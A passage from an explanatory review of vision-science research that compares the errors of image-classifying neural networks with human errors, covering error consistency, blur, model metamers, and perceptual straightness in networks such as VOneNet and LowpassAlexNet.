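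The table also shows that shape bias is a poor substitute for error consistency, since ViT-22B has a much higher shape bias than OpenCLIP but a lower κ. EVNet's higher shape bias is therefore weak evidence about which pictures it would miss.

Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, and earlier researchers had credited its human-like errors to its training as a generator. Wolff and colleagues suspected that the shrinking was responsible. They left OpenCLIP's weights unchanged and blurred the test pictures with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, which raised κ from 0.28 to 0.37 (last two rows). The blur also lowered accuracy by 6 points. Random extra errors would have reduced κ, so the new errors must have fallen on pictures that people also found hard.

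Their explanation is that people who see a picture for 200 milliseconds also work from a blurred version. Sensitivity to fine patterns drops at such short viewing times, and the blur that gave the highest κ closely matches the measured drop. Wolff and colleagues chose the strength of the blur on the benchmark itself, which inflates the result. But when they replaced it with a filter built directly from human sensitivity measurements published in 1979, κ was still 0.365. This strongly supports the explanation, at least for brief viewing. With more time, people make fewer errors and move their eyes, so the same blur might not help.

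Blur works much less well when it is part of training. Wolff and colleagues report that earlier networks trained on blurred pictures stayed well below 0.2, and suggest that such networks adapt to blur, so it no longer causes them the trouble it causes people. The same could be happening in VOneNet, whose trained layers come after the fixed filters and can adjust to their output. Putting the V1 block in front of a network already trained on ordinary pictures would test this, though the two parts would first need some way to fit together.

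Even with the blur, κ is still 0.06 below the human figure. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the best possible κ on the benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. That is well above the agreement between two people, because a classifier that failed exactly where most people fail would agree with each of them better than they agree with one another.

Other recent tests also find a gap. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted pictures for networks trained on web-scale data, reports κ between 0.15 and 0.45 for a range of large models. The upper figure can't be compared directly with the human 0.43, because the pictures are different and only one person saw each of them, so agreement between people can't be measured. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people with models at increasing levels of distortion. Two people agreed with each other more than almost any model agreed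 with people. Human accuracy also varied less than model accuracy from one kind of distortion to another.

### Images that only a network recognises

Error consistency depends on a network's final answers, so it can't locate the layer where the network departs from human vision. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) developed a test that can, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Much as Harrington and Deza did, they adjust random noise until a chosen layer responds to it as it does to a photograph, but they repeat this for many layers of each network. They call the resulting images model metamers. In a network whose signals pass only forwards, every later layer also responds almost identically to the metamer and the photograph, and the network gives both the same label.

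The researchers then show the metamer to people, who choose one of 16 categories. If the layer discards only what human vision also discards, people should still be able to name the object. This standard is easier to meet than the one for metamers of peripheral vision, which must look the same as the original.

Metamers from the early layers looked much like the photographs. Those from the last layers mostly looked like noise, and people named them at close to the chance rate of 1 in 16. This held for five ordinary networks and five trained on larger datasets. Training on repainted pictures, which raises shape bias, made the metamers no easier to name. Across 26 networks, accuracy on the altered pictures of the 2021 benchmark was not significantly related to how recognisable the metamers were. More training data therefore brings a network's errors closer to people's without making its late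 layers discard the same information that people do.

Feather and colleagues also tested VOneAlexNet, which had VOneNet's V1 front-end, against a plain low-pass design called LowpassAlexNet. It had no biological model and was an ordinary AlexNet with a blur before each step that shrinks a map of responses.

The blur prevents aliasing, in which shrinking turns fine detail into false coarse detail. If a row of responses alternates between +1 and −1 and the network keeps every second value, the result is +1, +1, +1, as though the surface were even. If the pattern starts one position later, the result is −1, −1, −1. Blurring first averages the pattern to about 0 wherever it starts.

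LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet were equally resistant to adversarial attack, and both were more resistant than the ordinary AlexNet. But in tests with 20 people, LowpassAlexNet's metamers were much more recognisable than VOneAlexNet's. The advantage was largest in the middle layers and nearly disappeared in the last ones. In this comparison, blurring before shrinking, a standard signal-processing step, brought the network's internal representation closer to human vision than the simulated V1 did, though neither fixed the final layers. LCL-V2Net blurs in the same way, so some of its gain in error consistency may come from this step and not from its resemblance to V2.

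Adversarial training made metamers from the late layers considerably easier for people to name, while training with random changes of the same size did not. People still named these metamers less accurately than ordinary photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so the benefit doesn't simply follow from robustness.

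The errors in the late layers seem to be particular to each network. Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to the other networks and found that those networks failed on much the same metamers as people did. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted one image to match the late layers of four CNNs in turn, ten steps at a time, for 40,000 steps. This reduced the influence of any single network's quirks and made the metamers recognisable. Ensembles of ordinary transformers didn't show this improvement. Lukas and colleagues judged recognisability with other networks and image-quality measures instead of people. This is a reasonable shortcut because networks and people agreed closely in the earlier study, but it doesn't directly test whether people can recognise the metamers.

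Feather and colleagues acknowledge that a network could pass the metamer test perfectly by copying its input from layer to layer, without recognising anything. Passing therefore means little unless the network is also accurate, though failing is still informative.

### Does a brain-like first stage carry through?

*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* found that the path of VOneNet's responses to a video became more curved again after its V1 stage. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a layer's responses to three successive frames, the curvature is the angle between the steps x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂, averaged over the video. Responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) give an angle of 0 degrees, and responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) give 90 degrees.

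The researchers used 12 short greyscale videos that Olivier Hénaff and colleagues had already tested on people. VOneNet's filters at first straightened the path that each video's frames trace through the network's representations. At the layer that adds noise, though, the path's curvature jumped far above that of the raw pixels, and the later trained layers didn't bring it back down.

Noise accounts for some of that jump. If the network draws new noise for every frame, the noise in frame 2 pushes the first step one way and the second step the opposite way. With noise alone, the average angle between successive steps would be about 120 degrees. The researchers repeated the test with the noise set to zero. Curvature after the V1 stage was lower but still rose, so the trained layers undo part of the straightening by themselves.

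PeriphNet, a model of peripheral vision based on the pooling statistics of Brown and colleagues, straightened the videos more at every stage, as did a model with centre-surround filters followed by Gabor filters. But both models consist entirely of fixed filters and do not classify anything, so they can't show whether a biological first stage improves the trained layers after it. In VOneNet, which does have trained layers after its biological first stage, the improvement did not last.

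The paper contradicts itself on whether adversarial training or the biological mechanisms straighten paths more. In one passage it says adversarial training does, and calls this puzzling, but in the discussion it claims the reverse. These statements could both be true of different comparisons, since the fixed filter models straighten strongly and the network with VOneNet's front-end does not. Among networks that classify images, adversarial training does better. Most of the adversarially trained ones ended with a straighter path than the pixels, while the ordinary ones ended with a more curved one.

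The same change can also make a network much more human by the metamer test but barely affect its straightness. Blurring before shrinking made AlexNet's middle layers much more human by the metamer test, but in a ResNet-50 it lowered curvature only slightly and left it above the level of the pixels. The straightness results come from only 12 videos of 11 frames each.

Of the front-ends in these experiments, only the V2 model showed a sizeable gain in human-like errors, and it constrains two layers of the network instead of one. Parthasarathy and colleagues ultimately want to train every stage of the ventral stream this way, each with a goal suited to its receptive fields. They stopped at V2 because later stages would need significantly larger images.
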